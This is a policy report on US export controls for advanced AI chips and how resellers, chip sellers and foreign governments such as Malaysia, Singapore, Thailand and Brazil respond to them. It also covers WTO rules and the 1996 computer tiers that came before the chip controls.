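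Prices give some idea of the gain. In October 2026, a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips reportedly sold for about $2.8 million in China and about $600,000 elsewhere, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*. That leaves $2.2 million per rack to cover the smugglers' costs and profits. If the only penalty were a fine of twice the gain, smuggling would be profitable whenever p was below one in three. The threat of prison makes the penalty much larger for anyone the United States can arrest. But the penalty may be close to zero for a shell company abroad with no assets and no other business, in which case hardly any realistic p would deter it.

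The model assumes that resellers know p, but they can only guess it from rumours and occasional arrests. It also assumes that every reseller decides whether to smuggle by weighing the potential profit against the risk, whereas many would never smuggle at any price.

### Moving to the easiest destination

Some of the clearest examples of business moving to avoid US controls were apparently lawful. In 2025 an Indonesian telecoms company bought 32 racks of Nvidia servers, with about 2,300 chips, for about $100 million, but only after finding a Shanghai AI start-up that would pay to use them remotely. The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chinese AI Company Worked Around U.S. Rules* traced the chips to a data centre in Jakarta and found no evidence that anyone had broken US law. If each chip had only the B200's TPP, the start-up would have had access to about 83 million TPP, roughly seven times the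 level at which the November 2026 rule requires a licence.

In July 2026 the Trump administration accused Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that develops the Kimi models, of using Nvidia chips in East Asian data centres. In early November CNBC reported that the company had also tried to get access to chips through data centres in Europe, according to UA.News' *Nvidia restricts chip sales over China leasing*.

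Moonshot also signed a $150 million contract to rent B300s in Indonesia and agreed to pay about half of it upfront, compared with the usual share of about 15 per cent. The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026) presents this as a sign of how badly Moonshot needed computing power. The provider may also have wanted protection in case the rules changed. After they did, Moonshot walked away from the deal and suspended talks on others, Korea JoongAng Daily reported.

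These cases show that Chinese demand moves abroad when companies can't buy chips at home. They are weaker evidence about the effect of uneven rules among the other countries. Even if Indonesia, Germany and Japan had had identical rules, Moonshot would still have looked for a foreign data centre, and it might have chosen Indonesia for its cheap land or spare capacity.

Nvidia's sales figures are a poor guide to how much trade has shifted to Singapore, because they reflect where the company sends its invoices. Nvidia booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, up 72 per cent in a year, CNA reported. But in mid-2025 the company said that products billed to Singapore were almost always shipped elsewhere, and that US-based customers accounted for 99 per cent of its revenue there from controlled data-centre products, according to Fortune (2025).

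The sanctions on Russia are a larger precedent. After Western governments restricted exports to Russia in 2022, European exports of many restricted goods to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose sharply, and some of the goods went on to Russia. The rerouted trade replaced only part of what Russia had lost, but it is good evidence that traders find an open route when a government closes the direct one. It doesn't show how traders choose between two countries that both require licences but apply the requirement differently, because exporters could ship many of these goods to Russia's neighbours without a licence.

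### Can a legal route replace smuggling?

A company that can buy chips lawfully has less reason to smuggle them. Suppose a licensed sale in the model earns a profit of 0.30. A reseller in a country where p is 0.15 expects only 0.10 from diversion, so it would do better to apply for a licence. Where p is 0.05, the reseller expects 0.70 from diversion and would ignore the legal route. A legal route therefore discourages smuggling best where enforcement is already fairly good.

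The H200 policy of January 2026 could have tested this idea, but the legal route was expensive and hardly anyone used it. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026) described a long list of required certifications and predicted that licences would be granted at least to exporters "with the courage and wherewithal to apply". Alvarez & Marsal's *BIS Revises Review Policy for H200 AI Chip Exports* (2026) advised companies to plan for uncertain timing and partial approvals.

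Sellers also had to pay the 25 per cent tariff. The Export Control Reform Act bars the government from charging fees for licence applications, and ArentFox Schiff suggested that the tariff might be a way to collect the money without breaking that rule. In its filing for the quarter to 26 July 2026, Nvidia (2026) said it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to its customers.

Nvidia's licensed chip sales to China made up less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to July and about 2.2 per cent, or $2.4 billion, in the next quarter. If each chip cost $20,000 to $50,000, Nvidia sold between 48,000 and 120,000 chips in that second quarter. BIS had approved about 880,000 for Nvidia, AMD and others by May. Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*, reports that interim chief executive Colette Kress announced on 17 November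 that the shipments had ended, without giving a reason.

China's own restrictions on purchases explain at least part of the weak sales. Nvidia took a $0.4 billion charge in the first half of its financial year for H200 stock and orders it no longer needed. A seller could therefore get a US licence, follow every condition and still lose money.

The high price of B300s in China in October suggests that the H200 licences hadn't removed the incentive to smuggle. But the B300 is much faster than the H200, so a buyer willing to pay $2.8 million for a rack of B300s might not accept H200s instead. Several years of legal access to better chips might have had a different effect.

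The November 2026 rule is closer to a test of the opposite change, because it closed off much of the lawful rental market. Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China* reports that owners of thousands of B300s began looking for new customers, and that one index of the hourly rental price fell from $7.72 in late October to $7.19. Doubts about the AI boom could also have lowered the price.

If chips become cheaper outside China while Chinese companies grow more desperate for them, smuggling becomes more profitable. In the model, raising the gain from 1 to 1.5 raises the expected profit at p = 0.20 from −0.20 to +0.20. The rule could therefore reduce Chinese access to rented chips but increase smuggling, unless enforcement also improves. In December 2026, it was too early to tell whether this was happening. The reported sellers were looking for other buyers, including American ones.

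### Why law-abiding companies turn down lawful business

Over-compliance means refusing business that the rules allow for fear of breaking them. Suppose a lawful sale earns a profit of 0.10, but officials might later treat it as a violation, with the same penalty of 5. The seller should refuse if the chance of that is above about 2 per cent. A smuggler who gains 1 can tolerate a chance of being penalised of up to 17 per cent. Unclear rules can therefore stop lawful, low-margin sales at a level of risk far too low to deter smuggling.

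Chip sellers have adopted limits on Chinese customers that differ from BIS's. According to TechRadar, Nvidia began telling data-centre operators in summer 2026 that most of their business had to come from outside China. It gave the instruction verbally, applied it worldwide and limited it to future contracts. Press accounts differ on whether Nvidia measured that share by an operator's revenue, its services or the chips it rented out.

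After the November rule, some sellers told neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to drop their Chinese customers altogether if they wanted more chips. CNBC's report to this effect appears in Singh, in *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*. For an operator with 20,000 B200s, the three limits work out as follows:

| Limit | Chips it could rent to Chinese companies |
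|---|---|
| Nvidia's, if it counts chips | 10,000 |
| BIS's, without a licence | 333 |
| Some sellers' | 0 |

The BIS figure assumes that no Chinese company is the main user of the chips. So an operator that rents 300 of its 20,000 chips to several small Chinese customers could obey the law and still lose its supplier.

The sellers' caution is understandable. The 90-day deadline applies to operators that already provide Chinese companies with a "significant volume of compute power", but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer pointed out that BIS hasn't defined that phrase. The rule also presumes that a seller knew of a restricted use if it ships without resolving gaps in a data centre's customer information. A ban on Chinese customers is easy to explain to a lawyer, while checking the customers of a customer's customer may cost more than the sale is worth.

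Nvidia also cut the number of Asian companies authorised to buy its AI chips by more than half in 2026. The total doesn't show whether this removed resellers that would have diverted chips or small, honest ones that couldn't afford the paperwork.

Some of the disruption after the November rule was ordinary compliance. Samsung and TSMC, which make chips for other companies, halted some shipments to Chinese customers while they waited for licences the rule required. Nvidia's halt on shipments to Southeast Asia is harder to classify because it reflected both the new licence requirement and confusion about how to apply. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary when Reuters' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* relayed the news on 26 November.

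Banks and investors can be stricter than BIS. After the rule came out, some bankers stopped issuing about $500 million of credit to Aolani, the Singapore cloud company that planned to serve ByteDance, according to CNA. ByteDance was considering whether to drop the deal.

DayOne, a data-centre company also based in Singapore, is ending its contracts with a Megaspeed unit that had rented 18 megawatts of capacity from it in Malaysia. BIS's blacklisting of Megaspeed restricts what that unit can buy. DayOne also had a financial reason to act, because it was hoping to sell shares in the United States and would have to remove every link to Megaspeed to win investors back, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg (*DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens*, in Hindustan Times).

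Another landlord, Bridge Data Centres, removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian sites in February 2026, nine months before the blacklisting. Its American lenders also tightened their loan terms. In both cases, private companies acted on suspicion about a particular tenant, which is a much better basis for action than a customer's nationality.

### Designing around the rules

Uncertainty can also lead companies to avoid American chips. In its filing, Nvidia warned that "the licensing process may not be resolved before significant business opportunities evaporate". It also said export controls had already encouraged some customers outside China to leave certain US chips out of their products so they could sell those products anywhere. A customer that switches to a Chinese or European chip doesn't have to comply with US licence conditions, so BIS loses its influence over how the customer uses the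 chip.

Companies also react to rules that don't exist yet. Nvidia warned its buyers about the Remote Access Security Act, which the House had passed but the Senate had not, and reported that the mere possibility of further controls had reduced demand. A chip that needs no export licence when engineers design it may need one by the time it is ready. After officials told Nvidia in April 2025 that it needed licences to export its H20 chip, the company took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and orders.

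Nvidia has good reason to emphasise these losses, because it must warn shareholders of risks in its filing and has long campaigned against the controls. Investors can check the accounting charges against later results, but Nvidia gives no numbers for its claim about customers leaving out US chips.

Economists have measured over-compliance more directly for earlier export controls. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), Crosignani, Han and colleagues studied US suppliers whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls. The suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including ones the controls didn't target. They were also less likely to take on new Chinese customers, because they feared those companies might pass technology to restricted ones, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

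The suppliers' share prices fell by more than expected, wiping out $130 billion in market value, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Decoupling from China?* (2024). That figure reflects investors' estimate of the total cost of the disruption, including sales that the controls actually prohibited, and not just the cost of over-compliance. The researchers found no evidence that the suppliers replaced their Chinese business with production at home or in friendly countries. In a later version of the study, Crosignani, Silva and colleagues also found that Chinese companies responded strategically to the controls.

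This is good evidence that controls on some companies deter suppliers from dealing with other companies. But the suppliers may have reacted to the severity of the controls, the risk of future ones or tension with China, and the study doesn't compare consistent controls with inconsistent ones.

### Do companies disobey rules that seem arbitrary?

People may be more willing to obey rules that they consider fair, even when nobody is watching. The closest test of inconsistency is a pair of experiments on individuals, which van Prooijen, Gallucci and Toeset (2008) report in *Procedural justice in punishment systems*. Participants played a trust game in which members of a group could cooperate or act selfishly. They cooperated less when only some members would be punished for acting selfishly than when all members would be.

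Comparing the experiment's consistent and inconsistent versions doesn't separate the effect of unfairness from that of weak deterrence, because some participants in the inconsistent version faced no threat of punishment. Licensing has the same problem. If BIS inspects only a few buyers, the others may divert chips because they resent the unequal treatment or because nobody is checking.

A chip reseller's situation is also very different from a trust game. Players in an experiment have small stakes and no lawyers, while an exporter has a compliance department and may go to court over millions of dollars. Fairness seems most likely to affect how exporters carry out duties that BIS can't easily enforce, such as reporting a suspicious customer or answering an official's questions fully. An exporter that thinks competitors get easier terms might do the minimum, though nobody seems to have tested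 this. Professional smugglers would presumably exploit a consistent rule as readily as an inconsistent one.

Unpublished criteria can also make it harder for companies to follow the spirit of the rules. Nvidia says in its filing that it has been incorrectly accused of following the letter of the rules but not their "spirit". A company can try to follow the spirit of a rule if officials have explained its purpose, but if similar buyers get different answers and BIS gives no reason, the company may only be able to follow the written text.

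### Lobbying instead of complying

When officials have wide discretion, persuading them can be worth more to an exporter than meeting a higher security standard. Suppose a licence would earn an exporter $1 billion and the application has a 60 per cent chance of approval. A better inventory system or a well-connected lawyer would each be worth up to $100 million if it raised that chance to 70 per cent. If officials approved every application that met a published standard, an exporter that met it would have no reason to pay the lawyer.

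Nvidia's dealings over the H20 show how hard it is to measure what lobbying achieves. In April 2025 the government reportedly paused its plans to restrict the chip after Jensen Huang attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's club in Florida. The day the pause was reported, officials told Nvidia that it would need licences after all, according to NPR's *Nvidia discloses that U.S. will limit sales of advanced chips to China* (2025). If the dinner had any effect, it may have delayed the restriction by only a few days. The government began granting H20 licences that August, which could reflect months of lobbying or a change in trade policy.

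A company with access to officials also gets information before its customers do. Nvidia reportedly didn't tell many of its major customers about the H20 restriction for days. A Chinese customer planning a data centre that week could have relied on rules that had already changed.

There is little sign that Nvidia lobbied instead of complying. In 2026 the company cut its list of Asian buyers and limited its customers' Chinese business while it continued to argue for looser controls. It may have set these limits partly to make its lobbying more credible. A large exporter can do both, but a small reseller can't get a meeting with the president. If it finds the licensing process hopeless, it can only give up the sale or break the rules.

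### Inconsistency or strictness?

Companies' responses in November 2026 don't show which of these matters more, because BIS changed several things at once. The new rule was stricter about Chinese users everywhere, left important terms undefined, and treated five countries and their local companies differently from others. Moonshot would probably have cancelled its Indonesian contract under an equally strict rule that treated every country the same. The sellers seem to have banned all Chinese customers more because of unclear terms and fear of penalties than because of unequal treatment.

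The clearest example of unequal treatment is Nvidia's decision to stop supplying local data centres in Southeast Asia while apparently continuing to supply American-owned ones. Nvidia was following an exemption in the rule, so its decision is evidence that companies obey unequal rules. It doesn't show that unequal treatment makes them less likely to comply.

A cleaner test would compare two groups of companies that face the same average chance of approval, average wait and penalties. Similar applications would always get similar answers in one group, while the answers would vary in the other. Researchers would then count how many companies in each group withdrew lawful applications, and inspectors would check how many of the delivered chips were still where they should be.

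Comparing rates of missing chips at American-owned and local data centres would be more practical, especially within Malaysia, where both deal with the same customs service and police. But it wouldn't isolate the effect of inconsistent licensing, because American-owned companies face a milder rule and usually have more to lose in the United States if investigators catch them.

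## How do recipient governments respond to unequal treatment?

Once a chip has left the United States, BIS can do little to check on it without the local government's help. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which the November 2026 rule singled out, have promised to help and asked Washington to explain what it wants. Brazil has been less enthusiastic. China stopped its own companies from buying most of the chips that BIS had licensed for them.

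### Malaysia

In July 2025 the US Commerce Department had a draft rule to restrict AI chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Bangkok Post's *Jitters over ban on AI chip exports*. The same month, Malaysia began requiring a permit for the export, re-export, transhipment or transit of high-performance AI chips of US origin. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) says Malaysia acted under pressure from Washington. The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments* commented that Malaysia had in effect become an extension of US export controls.

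The permit requirement gives Malaysian customs its own reason to stop a shipment, but it applies only to chips leaving or passing through the country. A company can still import chips and rent them to Chinese customers without a permit.

On 12 November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced a planned law on chips inside the country. Data centres would have to disclose how many GPUs they import, how much electricity they use, where they are and who runs them. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reported Johari as saying that some companies had rented space in local data centres, imported GPUs and later re-exported them. The Digital Ministry was still reviewing whether existing laws could be used against this practice. The review is odd because the permit rule had already been in force for 16 months, though the re-exports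 may have happened before it.

Malaysia's plan has gaps. The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reported that operators will have to disclose only GPUs under US export controls, and that the trade ministry did not yet have details of the operators' Chinese customers. The government expects to put the bill to Parliament in 2027, so the US deadline of 17 February for existing data centres may well pass before Malaysia has a law. An analyst at MBSB Research thought the lack of data was understandable because most operators had signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. Some operators provide only space, power and cooling for other companies' servers, and may not know who uses them.

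Electricity figures won't show exactly how many chips a data center has, or which kind. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* gave the rated power of an H100 as 700 watts and of a B200 as 1,000 watts. Chips rated at 7 megawatts in total could therefore be 10,000 H100s or 7,000 B200s. The uncertainty is greater in practice because chips often draw less than their rated power, and cooling and other equipment also use electricity. An inspector would need to count the chips, ideally by serial number. Johari did not say whether operators would have to report serial numbers or whether officials would visit.

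Malaysia's approach to Megaspeed changed within two weeks. On 12 November Johari had no plans to investigate its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, and could not see what law would apply if it had bought GPUs for its own use. A day later his ministry announced that it was working with customs to find out whether Speedmatrix had re-exported any GPUs. BIS blacklisted seven related companies on 23 November. The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* reports that Malaysia's investment authority then prepared to advise every data centre in the country not to host, lease space to or serve them. That seems to go further than US law, which restricts supplying listed companies with controlled goods but does not restrict renting them floor space. The ministry also pointed out that one of the three companies BIS had listed under Malaysia was Indonesian.

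In return, Johari wants the United States to tell Malaysia which companies intend to bring in GPUs (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*). BIS will now have this information for local buyers, because their suppliers need licences, but US law normally keeps licence applications confidential. Johari also said he had seen no documents showing that data-centre tenants had re-exported chips, and that investigators would check shipping manifests. Manifests may not reveal much, because the gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade figures could mean that smugglers did not declare their shipments.

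Malaysia has a lot of investment to protect. Data-centre and cloud projects made up 35 per cent of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. The Malaysian bank CIMB estimated that the US rule could cut economic growth in 2027 by up to 0.19 percentage points if it disrupted data centres for six months and delayed a quarter of construction. The second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "We will comply" in a Bloomberg interview carried by The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*.

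### Singapore

Singapore cooperates with US investigators but does not enforce US export controls. In February 2025 Tan See Leng, a trade minister, told Parliament that Singapore had no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral controls, though it expected companies to take them into account. CNA's *Singapore does not condone businesses who use local ties* reported that Singapore's own law on strategic goods follows multilateral agreements.

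Prosecutors therefore rely on local offences such as fraud. Later that month they charged three men with deceiving server suppliers about who would use the equipment. They can use such charges against smugglers who deceive people in Singapore, but a company that broke only US rules and deceived no one there might have committed no local offence.

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong responded to the November rule by offering to facilitate US checks on companies in Singapore. According to The Straits Times' *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, he said that the vast majority of chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country, and that the government knows "exactly how they are deployed" when they do. The newspaper cited 2025 figures in which Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's chip revenue but used only 1 per cent of the chips. If Wong is right, BIS may have aimed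 at the wrong part of the trade, because the new licence requirement depends on where chips physically go. It covers the closely tracked 1 per cent but not a Singapore middleman who orders chips for delivery to a country that needs no licence.

Singapore has also had trouble getting American help. Its police and customs began investigating Megaspeed in February 2025 and learned only around June that BIS was interested too. They then helped BIS inspect the company. When they asked for help tracing servers, the American server maker Supermicro gave very little, and Singapore raised this with US officials. Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, described the difficulty in CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* but declined to speculate about the reasons. US prosecutors may have been protecting their own case.

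On 17 November Teo spoke to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* reports that they discussed a shared interest in "consistent and clear rules" and agreed to work on practical arrangements for Singapore's users. BIS also planned briefings for industry. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) discloses that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it, so it is unclear how much Kessler can offer.

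### Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil

Thailand began tightening its checks before the rule. In May 2026 its Board of Investment and customs department announced joint monitoring of all electronics imports and exports, after unconfirmed reports that companies in Thailand were sending Nvidia chips to China. Much of the programme deals with false origin labels and firms that do only simple assembly, which matter more for tariffs than for controlling who uses a chip. The Nation's *Thailand Crackdown* reported that the board also said Thailand must "maintain neutrality and align our policies with both the US and China". A government can promise neutrality on trade in general, but it can hardly remain neutral while helping to keep American chips from Chinese companies.

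UDN reported that Prime Minister Anutin Charnvirakul at first played down the risk to Thailand. Later in November, the vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, warned that new data centres might not be able to finish construction without US approval. In a CNBC interview quoted in The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule*, she promised to act against any data centres that re-exported chips. The same article described the Malaysian and Singaporean responses but quoted nobody from Indonesia's government.

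Brazil's government did not rule out contesting or negotiating over the US rule restricting chip sales, and it set up a task force to measure the effects. But officials were not very worried, and they recognised how much influence the United States has as the main source of the chips, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips*.

ABES, an association of about 2,000 Brazilian software and technology firms, warned in Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026) that the exemption for American-owned buyers could create unequal competition between Brazilian companies and American subsidiaries. Antonelli (2026), in *Entre Washington e Pequim*, accepted that the security concern was serious but argued that the listing signaled distrust and limited Brazil's sovereignty over its technology.

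### China's limits on licensed purchases

Each approved Chinese buyer could purchase up to 75,000 H200s, according to a May 2026 Reuters report summarised in The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips*. This matches the pattern in the House committee's records. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick blamed the lack of shipments on Beijing, which he said was blocking the purchases to protect China's chip industry and avoid depending on the United States. The route may also have deterred buyers, because the chips had to pass through the United States before export, which raised fears in China of tampering.

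China later allowed in some H200s. Goel reported that by July several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. That is 13 per cent of what each could have bought from Nvidia under the apparent limit.

These purchase limits reduced H200 exports more than BIS's own volume caps did, but they seem to have little to do with unequal treatment. China would have the same reason to protect its chipmakers if every country faced identical US rules. Chinese companies also kept looking for Nvidia chips to rent abroad. When the November rule restricted such rentals, China's foreign ministry accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security, and its commerce ministry hinted at retaliation, according to The Thaiger's *Thailand among five countries facing new US AI chip restrictions*.

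### Switching to other suppliers

Chinese companies can turn to domestic chips, but supply is limited. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, most of them for China. Output has presumably grown since, but The Decoder still described shortages and weaker performance in May 2026.

Elsewhere, there is more talk of switching to Chinese technology than evidence of it. In July 2025 Pathom Indarodom, who runs the Thai technology company SVOA, told the Bangkok Post that Thailand might have to turn to Chinese technology if it lost access to Western chips. The only figure for a planned purchase comes from Malaysia, where a deputy minister announced in May 2025 that the country would deploy 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend AI processors by 2026. Her office retracted the remarks a day later. BIS had warned the week before the announcement that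 using Ascend chips could break US export controls.

Malaysia's disclosure plan could make Huawei chips slightly more attractive, because operators would not have to declare them. But the easiest replacement for a locally owned Nvidia chip is a rented one in an American-owned data centre, which needs no licence under the country rule. Analysts quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* (2026) expected the market to move towards renting. One also thought cloud companies might buy from several chipmakers to reduce their reliance on one. US controls would still apply to chips bought from AMD.

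### Could other governments follow the UAE?

A government can move from near-exclusion to favoured status within three years, as the UAE did. Other governments can see the reward because BIS announced it. They can't tell as easily how to earn it, because BIS cited military and economic reasons as well as the UAE's efforts to prevent diversion. Malaysia could copy those efforts, but it can't easily become a major US defence partner or supply $1 trillion in investment.

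Singapore's treatment is harder to explain. Singapore is a close US security partner that tracks its chips, prosecutes people who lie about them and helped BIS inspect Megaspeed. According to Singapore's account of the call, Kessler acknowledged its strong record of cooperation one day after his agency listed the country as a diversion risk. Perhaps BIS judged that middlemen in Singapore were a serious problem despite the government's efforts. If so, it could have told Singapore what measures would be enough.

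The review policies add to the unequal treatment. Under the November rule, according to A&O Shearman, officials presume approval for applications involving the UAE and the D:1 and D:4 countries, which include Vietnam and Saudi Arabia. In principle, an Emirati company that is not on BIS's approved list therefore has a better chance of approval than a Singaporean bank.

The rule gives governments an incentive to improve their export controls and their coordination with BIS, because doing so should help their companies get licences even if the country stays on the list. But law firms' summaries of the rule describe no procedure for removing a country from the list.

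### What WTO rules require

A government that objects to unequal treatment could in principle complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The relevant rules are in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on goods:

| GATT article | What it requires | A possible complaint about AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| I:1 | An advantage for goods going to one country must extend "immediately and unconditionally" to like goods going to any other member | Exporters need a licence for Malaysia but not for Japan |
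| XIII:1 | A member may restrict exports to another member only if it similarly restricts exports of like goods to all third countries | China has a volume cap and other countries have none |
| X:3(a) | Members must administer their trade rules "in a uniform, impartial and reasonable manner" | Two similar Malaysian buyers get different answers |

Article X:3(a) comes closest to addressing whether officials treat like applications alike. It generally covers how officials apply a rule, not what the rule says, so a rule doesn't breach it by naming five countries. In *Argentina – Hides and Leather* (2000), a panel held that traders should be able to expect the same kind of treatment over time, in different places and compared with other traders. Argentina had broken the article by letting its leather tanners take part in customs checks on exports of raw hides.

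Unclear criteria can also breach WTO rules. In *China – Raw Materials* (2011), a panel faulted China for allocating export quotas partly by companies' "operation capacity" without defining the term, although the Appellate Body, the WTO's appeal court, later set the finding aside on procedural grounds. A similar complaint about BIS would be hard to prove, because the Appellate Body has insisted on solid evidence for claims of biased or unreasonable administration, and most of that evidence is in BIS's confidential files.

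The United States would answer any of these complaints with Article XXI, the security exception. It lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including when the action relates to trade that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment, or is taken during a "war or other emergency in international relations". The United States holds that each member judges for itself whether the exception applies.

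WTO panels have reviewed whether members' security defences are valid. In *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), the panel decided that it could review whether an emergency existed. The member then chooses its response, but it must act in good faith, and the measure must have at least a plausible link to its security interests. Russia won because the panel accepted that its conflict with Ukraine was an emergency. In 2020, a panel accepted most of Saudi Arabia's security defence in a dispute with Qatar, but found no plausible link between the country's security and its failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster.

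In 2022, World Trade Organization panels twice rejected US claims that national security justified trade restrictions. One panel found that a global glut of steel did not amount to an emergency that could justify US tariffs. Another reached the same conclusion about the situation in Hong Kong, which the United States had cited to defend its rules on origin labels. A security defense of the chip controls would probably be stronger, because they concern military technology. The US government would still have to explain how restricting sales to a bank in São Paulo protects its security, but it could plausibly argue that the chips might be diverted to China.

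A government could win a WTO complaint and still gain nothing. The United States appealed both 2022 rulings to the Appellate Body, which has not had enough members to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocks appointments, so the rulings are not binding. When China filed a complaint about US chip controls in December 2022, the United States replied that the WTO is not the place to settle national security questions. Brazil may get more from its task force than from a WTO complaint.

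### Reform or resentment?

American pressure has probably produced some reforms. Malaysia introduced its permits the same month the draft US rule became public, and it announced the disclosure plan at the height of the Megaspeed scandal. The plan came four days before the November rule, so the rule can't have caused it, but Malaysia may have hoped to prevent such a rule. Matthias Hendrichs, a Singapore-based adviser to AI companies, said in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* that the restrictions show where Washington sees gaps in current checks.

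It is much less clear that unequal treatment rewards reform. Malaysia adopted the permits and was on the list 16 months later. It may have avoided something worse, such as a presumption of denial, or the permits may have done too little to stop smuggling. But a Malaysian official who has to argue for the next, more expensive reform can't point to any reward for the last one.

Brazil's press and trade associations have expressed plenty of resentment, but there is little sign so far that resentment has weakened cooperation anywhere. None of the five governments is known to have refused a US inspection since the rule came out. They depend on American chips, so open defiance would hurt them far more than it would hurt Washington. Resentment is more likely to show up in slow replies and half-hearted investigations, which outsiders would struggle to distinguish from the effects of a shortage of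 staff or data. Malaysia, for example, had not formally notified its data centres of the US rule by late November, but it was still waiting for Washington to clarify the rule.

Cooperation will also get more expensive for host countries. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast in October that Southeast Asia would have about 75 per cent of China's overseas AI computing by the end of 2026. Helping the United States find Chinese tenants could therefore cost a host country some of its largest customers, whereas stopping smugglers costs it little legitimate business.

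Brazil has the least information to act on, because BIS has not explained why the country is on the list. In Tribuna do Paraná's *EUA impõem restrições à venda de chips avançados para o Brasil*, Igor Lucena, an economist at the Getulio Vargas Foundation, attributed the decision to American displeasure with Brazil's regulation of big technology companies and with President Lula's criticism of Washington. He offered no direct evidence, but a government that believed him would have no reason to spend money on better customs checks.

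## What happened when fixed tiers and quotas were used instead?

The United States has twice tried to replace much of its case-by-case licensing of computing hardware with general rules that sorted countries into tiers, first for high-performance computers in 1996 and then for AI chips in January 2025. The computer tiers sharply cut the number of licences, but officials couldn't explain one of the main thresholds, and buyers could get round the limits by linking smaller machines together. The AI chip quotas never operated, so they are evidence of how governments and companies react to such a rule, but not of whether it works.

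### The computer tiers of 1996

In January 1996 the Clinton administration relaxed its export controls on fast computers and set different limits for four groups of countries. It measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). A desktop computer of 1998 with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip had a rating of about 408 MTOPS. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) set out the tiers:

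| Tier | Countries | What exporters could send without a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Western Europe, Japan and Mexico | Any computer |
| 2 | 106, including South Korea, Poland and Singapore | Up to 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50, including China, Russia, India and Israel | Up to 7,000 MTOPS for civilian users, 2,000 for military or weapons-related users |
| 4 | 7, including Iran, North Korea and Cuba | Almost nothing |

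Officials assigned each country to a tier on six criteria:

- its weapons programmes and the threat it posed;
- its membership of non-proliferation and export control agreements;
- the quality of its own export controls;
- its overall relations with the United States;
- any UN sanctions against it;
- its past licensing record.

Outsiders could check some of these, such as UN sanctions, but "overall relations" could justify almost any placement.

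The speed limits had a weaker basis. The administration relied mainly on a 1995 Stanford University study, which concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widespread to control, and that the same would be true of 7,000 MTOPS by 1997. GAO found no data or analysis behind that conclusion. The Stanford team was also supposed to assess how countries of concern could use the machines for military purposes but lacked the data, and the Defense Department made no threat assessment of its own. Officials also could not explain why they chose 2,000 MTOPS as the limit for military users in tier 3, when the study considered machines of twice that speed uncontrollable.

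### Fewer licences, and 17 computers in Russia

The tiers did reduce the number of individual decisions:

| Applications for high-performance computers | Fiscal 1995 | Fiscal 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 395 | 42 |
| Denied | 1 | 6 |
| Withdrawn without action | 63 | 77 |
| Total | 459 | 125 |

The share of applications approved fell from 86 to 34 per cent. Many easy cases no longer needed a licence, so harder cases probably made up more of the remaining applications. The fall therefore doesn't necessarily mean that officials became stricter.

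Exporters took over some judgements from officials. A company selling a 5,000-MTOPS computer to China had to decide whether the customer was civilian or military, because only a sale to a military customer needed a licence. Some government and industry officials doubted that companies had enough information to tell. Between January 1996 and September 1997, exporters sent 77 high-performance computers to China, none of them under an individual licence. Israel, in the same tier, received 48, including 18 under licence. The rule may have been applied as written, since Israel's computers were faster on average and some may have been for military users, but officials still reviewed a larger share of sales to a close American partner than to China.

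Exporters illegally sent 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 counts of breaking export laws and received the maximum fine, $8.5 million.

In 1997 Congress brought back part of individual review. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, and officials had ten days to object. Commerce also had to inspect every such computer after delivery. Inspectors could confirm where a computer was, but not what its owner used it for. China did not allow such visits until June 1998, when it reportedly agreed to them.

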